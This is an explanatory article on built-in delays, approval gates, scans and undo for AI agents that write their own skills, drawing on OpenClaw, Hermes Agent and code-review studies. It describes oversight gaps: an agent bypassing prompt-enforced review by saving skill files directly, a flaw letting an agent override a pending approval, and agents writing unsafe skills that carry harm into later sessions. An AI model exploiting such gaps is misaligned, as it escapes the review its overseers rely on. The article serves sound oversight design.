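# Built-in delays between an agent extending itself and using the extension

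## What a built-in delay is and what it has to achieve

A built-in delay is a minimum time that a system enforces between the moment an AI agent creates an extension of itself and the moment the agent can use it. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a file system or a company's accounts, that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. Some agents can write down a procedure that worked, program a new tool, or edit the standing instructions they read at the start of each session. Any such change that will shape the agent's later work is a self-extension, and without a delay it can take effect within seconds. The delay gives somebody time to examine the extension first, but it is easy to provide that time and wrongly assume that a review took place.

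### How an agent writes a skill

The simplest self-extension is a skill, a saved procedure that an agent loads and follows on later tasks. In Agent Skills, an open format developed by the AI company Anthropic, a skill is a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts and reference documents. At startup the agent reads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the whole file and follows it, running any scripts as needed. Nigam and Saboo (2026), in *Developer’s Guide to Building ADK Agents with Skills*, put a name and description at about 100 tokens (word fragments) and the full instructions at up to 5,000, so an agent can have dozens of skills available without reading many tokens at startup.

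People write many skills by hand, but agents can write them too. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) advises users to ask the model to record what worked, and what went wrong, in a skill. Nigam and Saboo of Google describe a skill whose only purpose is to write other skills, and they call an agent that has one "self-extending". They also recommend that a person read each new file before deployment, as in a code review. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), some agents also program new tools when the existing ones fail, while others look for useful tools before they need them.

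In an invented example, a small wholesaler's agent is asked on a Tuesday to match the month's bank payments to open invoices. Several payments are a few pounds short because foreign banks have deducted a fee. The agent works this out and marks the invoices as paid, and everyone is satisfied. It then saves a skill named "match-payments". The skill's third step is to check whether a payment is within 1% of the invoice and, if so, treat the difference as a bank fee and mark the invoice as paid. None of Tuesday's invoices was above £900, so the rule could not have cost more than £9 on any of them.

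The next week a new session starts, with no memory of Tuesday. The agent finds "match-payments" in its list, sees that the description fits, opens the file and follows it. One customer has paid £79,300 on an invoice for £80,000. The gap is under 1%, so the agent marks the invoice as paid and nobody chases the missing £700. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, a blog post from the makers of an open-source agent, raises the general worry that a bad skill can become part of how the agent works in future, whereas a user can ignore one bad answer.

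Activation is the moment from which the agent can use an extension. With no delay, "match-payments" activates on Tuesday as soon as the agent saves it; a seven-day delay would move that to the following Tuesday. (The Agent Skills format uses the same word for a later step, when the agent opens the file for a particular task.)

### Four safeguards that look alike

A delay is different from an approval, although people often treat it as a kind of approval. GitHub, which hosts many of the world's software projects, has a separate setting for each. Its page *Deployments and environments* lists a "wait timer", which holds a software release for anything from one minute to 30 days, and "required reviewers", which holds it until one of up to six named people or teams approves. A release with only a timer goes ahead when the time is up, whether or not anyone has looked at it, while a reviewer can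 approve a release seconds after it arrives if no timer is set.

The second setting is an approval gate, where the extension stays inactive until someone approves it, however long that takes. Its weakness is rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. Adding a delay to the gate doesn't prevent rubber-stamping, but it removes one motive for it, because approving in the first minute of the delay brings the extension into use no sooner than approving on the last day.

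An automatic scan is a program that reads the extension and blocks it or raises a warning if it finds something on its list. OpenClaw won't save a skill that contains a literal password, and Nous Research's *Skills System*, the manual for the Hermes Agent, describes a scanner that quarantines dangerous skills found in a project's files. A scan is quick and needs no waiting period. But a security scanner would pass "match-payments", because it has a bad accounting rule but no password or hostile command.

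Undo restores the earlier version after an extension has been active. In the wholesaler's case it would delete the 1% rule and leave the £700 uncollected. It may not fully restore the agent either. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent a standing self-description that asked for careful answers, then replaced it with one that asked for quick and decisive ones. After the agent had worked under the new text for a while and stored memories, Tallam restored the old text but left the memories in place. A second model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the change and fell only to 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift survived. This was one small experiment, with five test tasks and a model that is now old. Still, the mechanism is plausible. An extension leaves traces elsewhere while it is active, and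 a delay keeps those traces from forming.

These safeguards can be combined. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for foreign trade in which the agent can only propose a skill. The server validates the proposal and shows the user every file it would write. Nothing changes until the user confirms, and the system keeps one previous version that the user can restore. This design has a check, a gate and an undo, but no minimum wait. The user's confirmation applies to the stored copy of the proposal, so what goes live is what the user saw. A delay needs a similar rule, in which the wait has to restart whenever the text changes. Otherwise an agent could defeat the delay by accident if it saved a harmless draft on day one and revised it on day six, because the revision would go live after a single day.

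### When the time runs out

Every delay needs an expiry rule, which determines whether the extension activates or stays off if nobody has reviewed it when the time runs out. GitHub uses both rules. A release with a wait timer proceeds when the timer ends, but according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, a release that needs a reviewer fails automatically if nobody approves it within 30 days. EvoAgent's proposals also lapse if the user does not confirm them.

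If skills activate automatically when the delay ends, a reviewer who is ill for a week lets every skill from that week go live, and afterwards those skills look the same as ones that somebody read and found acceptable. The agent also stays independent. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as self-evolving only if it decides when and what to change without human approval at each step. An agent whose changes activate automatically after a delay still fits that definition, though it changes more slowly, while an agent that needs approval for each change does not.

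The case for automatic activation is that an absent reviewer should not block useful work. The strength of this case depends on how useful unread skills are, and the measurements conflict. *SkillsBench* (2026) had agents write skills, then gave the skills to fresh sessions of the agent without the reasoning behind them. In all three set-ups, these sessions scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than sessions with no skills, while curated skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) found that model-written skills help on average, but their effects vary widely and a fair number do harm. The first result suggests that leaving unread skills switched off improves performance, and the second that it gives up a modest benefit but avoids some damage. Neither result strongly supports activating skills unread.

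However, if new skills stay off until someone approves them, unread ones pile up, people complain that the agent has stopped learning, and the quickest way to clear the backlog is to approve everything in it.

### Examined, seen, acted on

For a delay to stop a faulty extension, somebody has to examine it before it activates, see the fault, and then do something about it. The chance of success is the product of the three:

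P(stopped) = P(examined in time) × P(fault seen, if examined) × P(acted on, if seen)

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the same chain in more detail in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They say people who oversee an AI system must get the relevant information in time, notice it, interpret it correctly, be able and authorised to intervene, and have an intervention available that would work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) similarly emphasises two of these conditions: access to the relevant knowledge and the power to change the outcome.

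A longer delay directly raises only the first factor, the chance that someone examines the extension in time. As an invented example, suppose that someone examines 50% of extensions in time, an examination reveals 40% of faults, and the reviewer acts on 90% of the faults found. The chance of stopping a faulty extension is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 18%. If a longer delay meant that someone examined every extension, the chance would rise to 36%. With the other two factors unchanged, no delay could raise it further.

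The formula describes a delay that ends in automatic activation. If unreviewed extensions instead stay off, a faulty one is activated only if someone approves it, and the same chain then applies to approved extensions. The first factor is zero when someone approves an extension without examining it.

The second factor is hard to raise because a bad skill can read well. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* found that the plausibility of a skill's text does not reliably predict whether the skill helps. "Match-payments" is tidy and clear, and each step has a reason. To find the fault, a reviewer has to think of an £80,000 invoice, which appears nowhere in the file. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag, and experiments have shown that it lowers this factor further. The third factor depends on the workplace.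 The reviewer needs permission to block the skill and has to think the fault is worth the trouble. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output. A reviewer working under such targets may well see the 1% rule, dislike it and let it pass.

### Why a longer queue is not more review

A longer wait changes even the first factor less than one might expect. In another invented case, an agent writes 40 skills a week, a proper reading of one takes ten minutes, and the reviewer has two hours a week, spread evenly over the days. Reading everything properly would take six hours and 40 minutes, so the reviewer can either read 12 skills properly and leave 28 unread, or give all 40 three minutes each.

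Lengthening the delay from one day to seven raises the number of skills waiting at any given time from five or six to 40. But the reviewer still has two hours for every 40 new skills, enough to read 12 properly or spend three minutes on each. The switch helps a little at first, because nothing new activates for six days and the reviewer can get about ten readings ahead before the old rate returns.

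A delay can be too short. If the reviewer does both hours on Friday and the delay is one day, only the five or six skills written since Thursday are still waiting. The rest of the week's skills are already live, and the reviewer has nothing to review for about half of the two hours. A seven-day delay fixes this. As far as reading goes, a delay should be as long as the longest gap between two review sessions, including holidays, and extra days add almost nothing. Changing the figures would take fewer skills, more reviewing hours, or a way of sorting the queue so that the 12 proper readings go to the riskiest skills.

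Without such sorting, the chain also helps in choosing between 12 ten-minute readings and 40 three-minute ones. If the reviewer is equally likely to act on a fault either way, the shorter readings stop more faults only when each is more than 30% as likely to reveal a fault as a longer one. That depends on how sharply detection falls as reading speed rises, which researchers have studied mainly in code review.

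The expiry rule determines what happens to the 28 skills each week that get no proper reading. If skills activate automatically, these go live every week. Otherwise they accumulate, and after ten weeks 280 are waiting. EvoAgent limits this backlog by capping the number of open proposals per user and letting old ones lapse.

### What the time is for

A delay gives the reviewer time to read the extension, but it also allows time for evidence to arrive from elsewhere, which does not depend on the reviewer's two hours. When strangers are already running the same software, some of them may find the fault while everyone else waits. A private skill has no outside users, so if "match-payments" sits in a folder for seven days and nobody runs it, the wait produces no new evidence. Testing it on last year's invoices during that time would probably have exposed the 1% rule in a few minutes.

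The delay's remaining use is to let the person reconsider. The person who wanted the skill on Tuesday, pleased that the invoices were finally done, may decide by Thursday to check short payments by hand after all. Reconsidering requires no reviewer or new facts, as long as the person can still reverse the decision.

Existing delays help in different ways. A code review queue gives reviewers time to read the code and little else. Waiting periods for new software packages rely mostly on other people finding problems in the meantime, while cooling-off rules give buyers time to reconsider. A staged rollout produces evidence by having a small share of users run the change first. So the success of waiting periods for public packages is only weak evidence for putting the same wait on an agent's private skills, because nobody else is running that code.

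## Agents that write their own skills: OpenClaw and Hermes Agent

In May 2026, agents using OpenClaw's Skill Workshop feature could normally only propose a skill, and a person decided whether to put it into use. By late November, agents changed their own skills immediately, and the user could undo a change afterwards. None of the versions that OpenClaw documented in between made a new skill wait a minimum time before the agent could use it. Skill Workshop is still relevant to built-in delays because its developers tried most of the alternatives within about seven months.

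### From proposals to immediate changes

In May, Skill Workshop was an experimental add-on, off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin*. Once a user turned it on, each new skill became a proposal, which stayed out of the agent's skill folder until someone approved it. The agent could write a proposal itself. The add-on also searched the user's messages for phrases such as "next time" and "from now on", and a second run of the model periodically reviewed recent work for anything worth saving. That second run had no tools and could only write a proposal.

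Users could choose to have proposals applied automatically if they passed a security scan. OpenClaw advised against this for agents that often read hostile email or web pages, and for skills shared across a large team. It told users to start with approval and switch only after seeing what kind of skills the agent proposed. A user who follows this advice and then switches stops reading proposals after a trial period. Reading the first 20 proposals teaches the user a good deal about their usual quality but little about rare faults. If one skill in 50 has a serious fault, there is a 67% chance that none of the first 20 has one (0.98^20).

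The blog post of 3 June argues for reviewing skills before use. OpenClaw kept each pending skill in a file named PROPOSAL.md, which the agent does not load as a skill. One screen showed the user proposals one at a time, with buttons to use, tweak or skip each. The post emphasizes tweaking most, on the grounds that generated work is often almost right and may need only a missing step or a safer fallback.

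Later in June, OpenClaw still asked the user for approval by default whenever an agent tried to apply a proposal. By mid-July, OpenClaw had reversed that default, so an agent could apply a proposal without approval, though still as a separate step. The July edition of OpenClaw's *Self-learning* nevertheless said that every learned procedure would stay pending until an operator had reviewed and applied it. That was true of the background run, which could not apply anything, but an agent in an ordinary conversation could. A flaw, since fixed by OpenClaw, had also let an agent's request override the pending state.

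OpenClaw waited for 30 seconds of inactivity before the model reviewed the conversation in the background. The July edition calls this review "deliberately delayed", but the delay came before the draft existed, so it gave nobody time to read the draft.

Automatic learning became the default with OpenClaw 2.0, which came out on 30 August. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counts 933 contributors and more than 16,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, in that release. According to OpenClaw's release notes, *v2026.8.1*, new installations started in automatic mode and upgraded ones kept their earlier setting. In automatic mode, an agent could create skills, improve the ones it had made through Skill Workshop, and repair one in the same turn that it proved wrong. It could only suggest changes to skills the user had written.

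The notes contain little explanation for these changes. The entry "Make self-learning automatic by default" has none, and the only reason given in "Remove redundant Skill Workshop approval prompts by default" is the word "redundant".

According to an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, automatic mode in version 2026.10.4, the stable version in mid-October, edited skills directly and kept no snapshot for restoring the old text. The default setup therefore had no approval step and no built-in undo. A user who wanted to review everything had to change two settings, because the approval setting applied only to proposals and the background review made no proposals in automatic mode.

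A test version of 15 October then removed proposals. Every change now took effect immediately, and OpenClaw kept the previous version so that the user could restore it. For people who had chosen to review proposals, the upgrade turned off automatic learning and exported their waiting drafts to an archive without installing them. They got no new skills until they picked another setting. The guide cites pull requests 161057 and 168577 for the change, but neither the guide nor OpenClaw's later manual gives a reason.

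The late November manual describes the same default, in which changes apply immediately and can be undone. It also describes an optional "propose" mode, in which the background review saves drafts instead of changing skills. A new skill is available on the next turn of the conversation, though OpenClaw uses waiting times elsewhere in the feature. A background review normally starts after 30 seconds of quiet, a skill must go unchanged for a day before a daily routine may shorten it, and a skill unused for 30 days goes into an archive.

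### What the user gets to see

Under either arrangement, the user needs to know that a skill has changed. According to the November edition of OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, after a background review changes something, the browser interface shows a row marked "Learned" with a link to the skill and an undo button. Notifications about these changes are off by default in other channels and are never sent to Slack. Someone who talks to the agent only through a messaging app may therefore not know that there is a change to undo.

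Where a notice does appear, it is short. In OpenClaw's sample notice, the agent "tightened the rollback step" in a skill called "deploy-staging". For the wholesaler's "match-payments" skill, a truthful notice might be "added a step for bank fees". A busy user would have no reason to open the file, so the rule that writes off anything under 1% would stay.

The approval prompt was not much more informative. According to OpenClaw's September manual, *Chat and CLI authoring*, it listed the proposal's identifier, the skill it would change, a short description, the number of supporting files and the size of the text. It did not include the text itself, so a user who approved from the prompt alone had not reviewed the skill, however long they took. If the prompt expired before the user answered, the proposal stayed pending and unchanged.

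In propose mode, OpenClaw holds up to 50 drafts per agent without announcing them, and the agent cannot load any of them as a skill. Once 50 are waiting, background reviews save nothing new. The May plugin had the same limit but dropped older proposals to keep the newest. Under the new rule, if a user never looks at the drafts, the agent's background learning eventually stops, and the user probably doesn't notice. This loses useful skills, but it is safer than activating them unread. Propose mode covers only background learning, so an agent can still write a skill straight into use when the user asks for one.

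A user can read a draft of a changed skill as a diff, which shows the lines the agent added and removed. The user can also ask the agent to review all the drafts alongside the skills they would change. The agent then merges related drafts, recommends which to keep, and asks before saving any. This saves reading time, since 30 overlapping drafts may shrink to six. However, the agent is recommending which of its own drafts to keep. If the model judged the 1% rule sensible on Tuesday, it will probably do so again on Friday, so its recommendation is not an independent check.

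Nous Research's Hermes Agent has a comparable setting, called write approval, which is off by default. When it is on, the agent stages its changes, and the user can inspect them as diffs or approve them all at once. Bulk approval is convenient for users who have already read the diffs, but it is also the easiest option for users with approval fatigue, and the approval looks the same afterwards in either case.

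So both products can wait for a person, and neither imposes a minimum time.

### Tying an approval to the text

During any wait, the text can change after someone has read it. OpenClaw handled this problem while it still had proposals, and a built-in delay would need much the same mechanisms.

The August release tied every decision to the exact revision the user had reviewed. If the agent changed the proposal afterwards, the user had to review it again. Software usually enforces this with a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so a system can compare the hashes of the approved text and the text about to go live, and block the new text if they differ.

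That protects against changes to the proposal, but the skill that it modifies can change as well. Suppose step 3 of "match-payments" is to flag short payments for a person, and a reviewer reads a proposal to add the line "treat refunds as in step 3". If another change then makes step 3 write off short payments, the approved line will make the agent write off refunds instead of flagging them. According to OpenClaw's *How Skill Workshop works*, an update proposal also recorded the hash of the live skill, and became stale if that skill changed before anyone applied the proposal. OpenClaw also ran its security scan again just before applying the proposal.

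With a long delay, this second protection would slow a skill's improvement. Suppose an agent proposes one improvement to the same skill every day, and each must wait seven days. All seven proposals are based on the current version, so when the first goes live, the other six become stale. The agent then has to rewrite them against the new text and restart their waits, so the skill would get about one improvement a week. Combining the improvements in a single draft doesn't help if the agent revises that draft every day, because the wait would restart each time and the skill would never change. For the delay to work, the system would have to collect changes until a fixed day and then freeze the text. Teams that keep their skills in a shared code repository get something close to this by sending changes through pull requests.

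The rule also has to bind the agent. The September manual told agents to use the Skill Workshop tool and not to edit skill files directly during ordinary work. OpenClaw's *Proposal content, support files, and the agent tool* says that this rule was "advisory and prompt-enforced", and that a hard guard was not possible at that point in the system. An agent with ordinary access to files could therefore bypass review by saving a file in the right folder. It could do this without intending to evade review, since saving files is a large part of such agents' work.

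A delay would need firmer enforcement than an instruction to the agent. The skill loader could enforce it by ignoring any file whose hash had not been on a waiting list for the required number of days. The agent would have no write access to the list, and the check would apply to files created by any tool.

### Checks without a waiting period

Programs can also examine a skill before use, without needing days to do it. The scanner in OpenClaw's May plugin blocked text that told the agent to ignore earlier instructions, commands that downloaded a program and immediately ran it, and code that seemed to send secret settings over the network. Commands that delete files on a large scale triggered only a warning, which did not stop the skill.

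By September other developers could plug in their own evaluators, which received the proposed skill and the existing version and returned a verdict of pass, revise or block. Only a completed "block" stopped a proposal from going live, so a proposal could still go ahead if the evaluator crashed. A delay has the same weakness if extensions activate automatically when it ends, even if the reviewer was ill and never checked them.

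The most thorough check in the November version applies only when a daily routine shortens a skill file larger than 12 kilobytes by moving some sections into separate files. A separate model call then compares the old and new texts rule by rule, looking for rules that the rewrite dropped, weakened or added. The rewriting model gets one chance to fix any problems, and if a second comparison still finds some, the skill stays as it was. The manual lists no such comparison for a newly learned skill, which has to pass the security scan and validation of its format and size. For "match-payments", someone would need to ask whether a new rule would be safe on other tasks. That is harder for a second model to judge than whether two texts contain the same rules, because there is no original to compare with.

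A study of skill misevolution published in August 2026 gives some idea of how much such checks can achieve. It tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method on 525 tasks. All of them wrote unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into a new session. In the other six, a reviewer who used a delay to block every unsafe skill would have prevented no harm in later sessions.

The study's safeguard, SafeEvolve, checks a skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent retrieves it for a new task. These checks reduced harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0% without delaying any skill. They also reduced usefulness somewhat, as one would expect from a filter that sometimes blocks or weakens helpful skills.

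No delay can replace the check at retrieval. Anyone who reads "match-payments" during a waiting period sees only the file and has to imagine an invoice for £80,000. At retrieval the actual invoice is available, so the check can assess whether writing off £700 is acceptable, which is much easier than judging whether a 1% tolerance could ever go wrong. But the check has to run every time the agent uses the skill, and a person could not keep up.

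These figures make a compulsory wait harder to justify. If automatic checks remove most of the harm within seconds, the value of adding a delay depends on what a human reader would find in the remaining 4.0%. Those cases got past two checks, so they are unlikely to be obvious. The study did not measure what people would have caught in a week of reading, or whether a delay alone would do better or worse than the checks.

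### What undo can and cannot restore

OpenClaw lets the user undo changes to skills by pressing a button, typing "undo" in the conversation, or picking an earlier version from a list. Undoing a review restores each skill's text from before the review and archives any skill the review created. OpenClaw also saves the current copy before restoring an old one, so the user can reverse a mistaken undo.

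The great advantage of undo over a delay is that it takes effort only when a skill turns out to be bad, while a delay holds up every good skill. Suppose the wholesaler's agent writes 20 skills. Nineteen save £10 a week each, and the other loses £700 a month. A one-week delay gives up £190 in savings (19 × £10). If the firm would otherwise take two months to notice the fault, it would lose £1,400. In the earlier example, a delay had an 18% chance of stopping a faulty skill, so here it would save £252 on average, which makes it slightly better than undo alone. If the firm would notice the fault within a week, the loss would be about £160 and the delay would save only £29 on average, so undo alone would be better. If nobody reads anything during the wait, the firm still gives up the £190 but is no more likely to catch the faulty skill.

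So the choice depends heavily on how long a fault goes unnoticed. If a skill for publishing a website contains a wrong command, it fails the first time the agent runs it. OpenClaw's agents repair learned skills that have misled them, so this fault may be gone before the user hears of it. "Match-payments" never fails in that sense. It marks every invoice as paid, so the agent has no reason to look again, and the loss shows up in the accounts months later, if at all.

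By then, undo may have become less useful. OpenClaw saves a version of a skill before every change and keeps the newest ten, so the tenth change after a bad edit removes the last clean version. If an agent patches a skill every working day, that happens in two weeks. The user can still remove the bad rule by hand, but has to know which rule it is. If a skill was faulty from the start, there is no clean version to restore, and the user can only archive it.

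The fault can also spread. When two learned skills cover the same kind of task, OpenClaw's background review merges them and archives one. If "match-payments" has been merged into a broader bookkeeping skill by the time somebody notices the missing £700, restoring or archiving the original skill leaves the 1% rule in the broader one. Later reviews may also draw on conversations in which the agent followed the rule. OpenClaw keeps facts and preferences in a separate memory, and undoing a change to a skill does not change what is stored there.

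Tallam's *Layered Mutability* reports a small test of this last problem. When the agent's old self-description was restored but its memories were kept, about two-thirds of the change in style remained. The experiment is by a single author and measures a style of answering, not harmful behaviour. The share could be very different for a bookkeeping rule, which the agent may stop applying once it is gone from the file.

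The operator could restore the memories too, if the system had saved everything together at the moment of the change. But this would erase whatever the agent had correctly learned since then, which could be a lot after two months. The £700 would also still be uncollected, and the customer would now have a record showing the invoice as paid.

Rejecting an extension before its first use avoids all of this, because an extension that has never run has left no memories, merged skills or wrong entries in the accounts. A delay provides that benefit only if somebody rejects the extension during the wait. If nobody reads "match-payments" during the week and it goes live, it leaves the same traces a week later. A trial run on old invoices during the week could leave traces too, so the wholesaler should run it on a copy of the agent and then delete the copy.

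## Code review: what reviewers find in changes that wait for approval

Many software teams already require approval for every code change, through a process called code review. Their tools timestamp each step, so researchers can reconstruct how long millions of changes waited. Waiting time runs from when a change arrives to when someone decides on it. The tools usually don't record reading time, the much smaller part of that period that a person spends examining the change. A built-in delay makes a change wait without ensuring that anyone reads it.

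### From pull request to merge

To change a shared program, a developer edits a copy and then opens a pull request, which shows colleagues the diff and a short description. Tests run automatically. One or more colleagues read the diff, comment on particular lines, and either approve the change or ask for a revision. Once the change has the approvals that the project requires, somebody merges it into the shared code. Normally there is no minimum time between opening a pull request and merging it.

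*Modern Code Review* (2018), by Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, draws on interviews with 12 people at Google, a survey of 44, and logs of 9 million changes. The median change was 24 lines long and the median wait was under four hours. Developers reviewed about four changes a week, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer. At 200 lines an hour, a common recommendation for careful review, 24 lines take about seven minutes to read. If Google made every change wait at least 24 hours, the typical wait would be more than six times as long, but the reading time would not change.

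### Reading speed and faults found

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) used data on review speed from two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The programs came from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers log their own working time and defects. Review speed affected the share of defects found, even after the analysis allowed for differences in the developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviews found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

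These developers were checking their own programs, mostly as course work, and they chose their own speed. Someone who already suspected a fault may have slowed down and then found it, which would make slow reading look more effective than it is. Even at the recommended speed, the developers missed a large share of the code defects.

*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects several older studies of formal inspections at higher speeds, including these measurements by Russell from 1991. The last column is the product of the other two.

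| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

When inspectors worked five times as fast, they found 78% fewer errors in a given amount of code but about the same number per hour.

The earlier choice between 12 ten-minute readings and 40 three-minute ones depends on how much detection falls when reviewers read faster. The short readings are better only if each is more than 30% as likely as a long one to reveal a fault. In Russell's figures, tripling the speed reduced detection per line to about 41% of its earlier level, so the short readings would be slightly better. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports data from one company that favor the long readings. Programmers who reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of its defects, while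 colleagues at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. At roughly three and a half times the speed, detection was about a fifth as high, which is below the 30% threshold. However, this comparison mixes the effect of speed with that of having someone else read the code.

All these figures count every fault equally. This matters for skills because a quick reader can spot a missing step but may have almost no chance of seeing in three minutes what is wrong with the 1% rule in "match-payments". For serious faults like this, a few long readings of the riskiest skills are probably better than many short ones. The recommended rate of 200 lines an hour doesn't apply directly to skills, because a line of English can cover far more cases than a line of code.

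### When every change has a review

A team can review every change and still review badly. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied four releases of three large open-source programs, Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component (a folder of code), they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They then checked whether this count was related to how reviewers had handled the component's changes, controlling for factors such as its size, earlier defects and number of occasional contributors.

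Components with more reviewed changes tended to have fewer defects, but the link was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. It was weak in Qt 5.0.0, where 222 (18%) of the 1,201 components whose changes had all been reviewed still had a defect after release, compared with 32 (23%) of the other 138.

What reviewers did mattered more consistently. Among components with full review coverage, those whose changes more often went in without any comment from a colleague had more defects in all three releases that had enough data. In both Qt releases, the model predicted at least two defects in a typical component once more than 71% of its changes had gone in without discussion. In Qt 5.0.0 it predicted five once authors had approved at least 84% of the changes themselves. (The model rounds fractions up, so five means anything above four.)

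This suggests that an approval record alone is weak evidence of a good review. It doesn't prove that a lack of discussion causes defects. Some of the Qt components with the least discussion existed only to support older software, and a team that has lost interest in a component may also test it less.

McIntosh and colleagues also tried to measure haste. They counted a review as hasty if approval came sooner than someone reading 200 lines an hour could have finished. For a 400-line change, that meant approval within two hours of its arrival. They point out that this measure misses reviewers who leave a change alone for days and then rush through it, because reviewers do not record how long they spend reading.

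A built-in delay would make this measure useless. After a compulsory seven-day wait, no change shorter than 33,600 lines could count as hasty, even if the reviewer opened it for ten seconds on the last afternoon. If an organisation's "hasty review" figure fell to zero after it introduced a delay, it would learn nothing about its reviewers from the drop.

### What reviewers comment on

Reviewers who take their time may still be looking for something other than serious faults. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft, and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. People gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but the reviews dealt with defects less than they expected.

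*The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that most of the comments in that study were about style, minor improvements and the author's intent. It also cites Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors. The paper argues for giving up human inspection, so it has reason to emphasise such findings. But Microsoft developers also complained to Bacchelli and Bird that reviews dwelt on small logic errors and neglected deeper design problems.

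Kemerer and Paulk's developers found more than half of the defects in their code, but they were searching their own small programs specifically for defects, while a Microsoft reviewer was reading a colleague's change to a huge system. Their figure is also a share of defects, whereas the Microsoft figure is a share of comments. If a reviewer makes nine comments about naming and one that prevents a crash, only a tenth of the comments concern a defect, but the review may have found every defect.

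A reviewer with the habits that Bacchelli and Bird describe might ask the agent to define "short payment" in "match-payments" and to put step 4 before step 3. Both suggestions would improve the file but leave the 1% rule in place. However, the reviewer would now know that the rule exists. When a customer's balance looks odd in March, the reviewer may think of the skill at once, and the fault might last two weeks instead of two months. Researchers have repeatedly found that spreading knowledge is one of the main benefits of code review. For a self-extension, that knowledge makes undo more useful even when the reviewer has missed the fault.

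### Review of code that agents write

Most of the recent studies of agents' code use AIDev, a collection of over 932,000 pull requests from GitHub. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) describes its most used part, which has 33,596 pull requests by agents in 2,807 fairly popular projects. Only 1,797 developers submitted them, or about 19 each. Gaps in the data affect every study that uses it. For example, the data does not show whether an agent acted on its own or a person asked for the change.

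*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used a different collection, tracing the history of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In May 2025, the median merged change had waited about 20 minutes if an agent wrote it and about five hours if a person did. By early 2026, those waits had grown to two or three hours and about eight hours. Over the same period, the share of agents' merged changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for people's changes. Many projects seem to have merged agents' changes without review at first and started reviewing them later.

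Half of the agents' changes received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's changes. In an average project, the person who invoked the agent was the only person involved in 40% of the agents' changes, while the author was the only person in the discussion of 21.5% of people's changes. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the person who invoked the agent can reasonably be seen as an independent reviewer, if the agent is considered the author, or as someone reviewing their own work, if the agent is considered a tool.

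The same question arises for a skill. At the wholesaler's, the natural person to approve "match-payments" is whoever asked the agent to match the payments. That person knows the invoices best, but was pleased with the agent on Tuesday and wants the skill to work.

Projects also seemed to choose which changes to review. In projects that merged some changes unread, 69% of the agents' changes to tests got no human review, compared with 41% of their reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. This roughly sorts changes by risk. Reviewers could do something similar during a delay for skills, spending a long time on any skill that can write off money and looking only briefly at one that formats reports.

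Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) report in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev had no review. Of the reviews that did take place, 59% came entirely from AI agents. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopt coding agents.

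Duma and colleagues counted comments, so their 61% figure doesn't distinguish an approval without a comment from no review. The figure also depends heavily on the project. In projects where they could compare agents with people, 29% of the agents' changes and 35% of people's changes had no review. A human took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of people's.

The humans' comments differed. The figures below are the number of comments that Duma and colleagues counted in these projects divided by the number of pull requests.

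| Comments per pull request | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| All comments, including those by AI reviewers | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Comments by humans | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Comments by humans, leaving out commands to agents and other software | 0.43 | 0.74 |

So whether agents' changes get more attention depends on whose comments are counted. This may explain why *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the changes of four out of five agents received more comments on average than people's changes, and took this as a sign of more active reviewers. If it counted comments by AI reviewers, people may not have done any extra reading. Even the last row of the table overstates how much people reviewed, since it includes remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me).

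### Longer waits, fewer comments

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for a built-in delay because it followed individual reviewers over time. It covered 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, 11,429 reviews in all, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

The median time between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth, although the changes did not get smaller.

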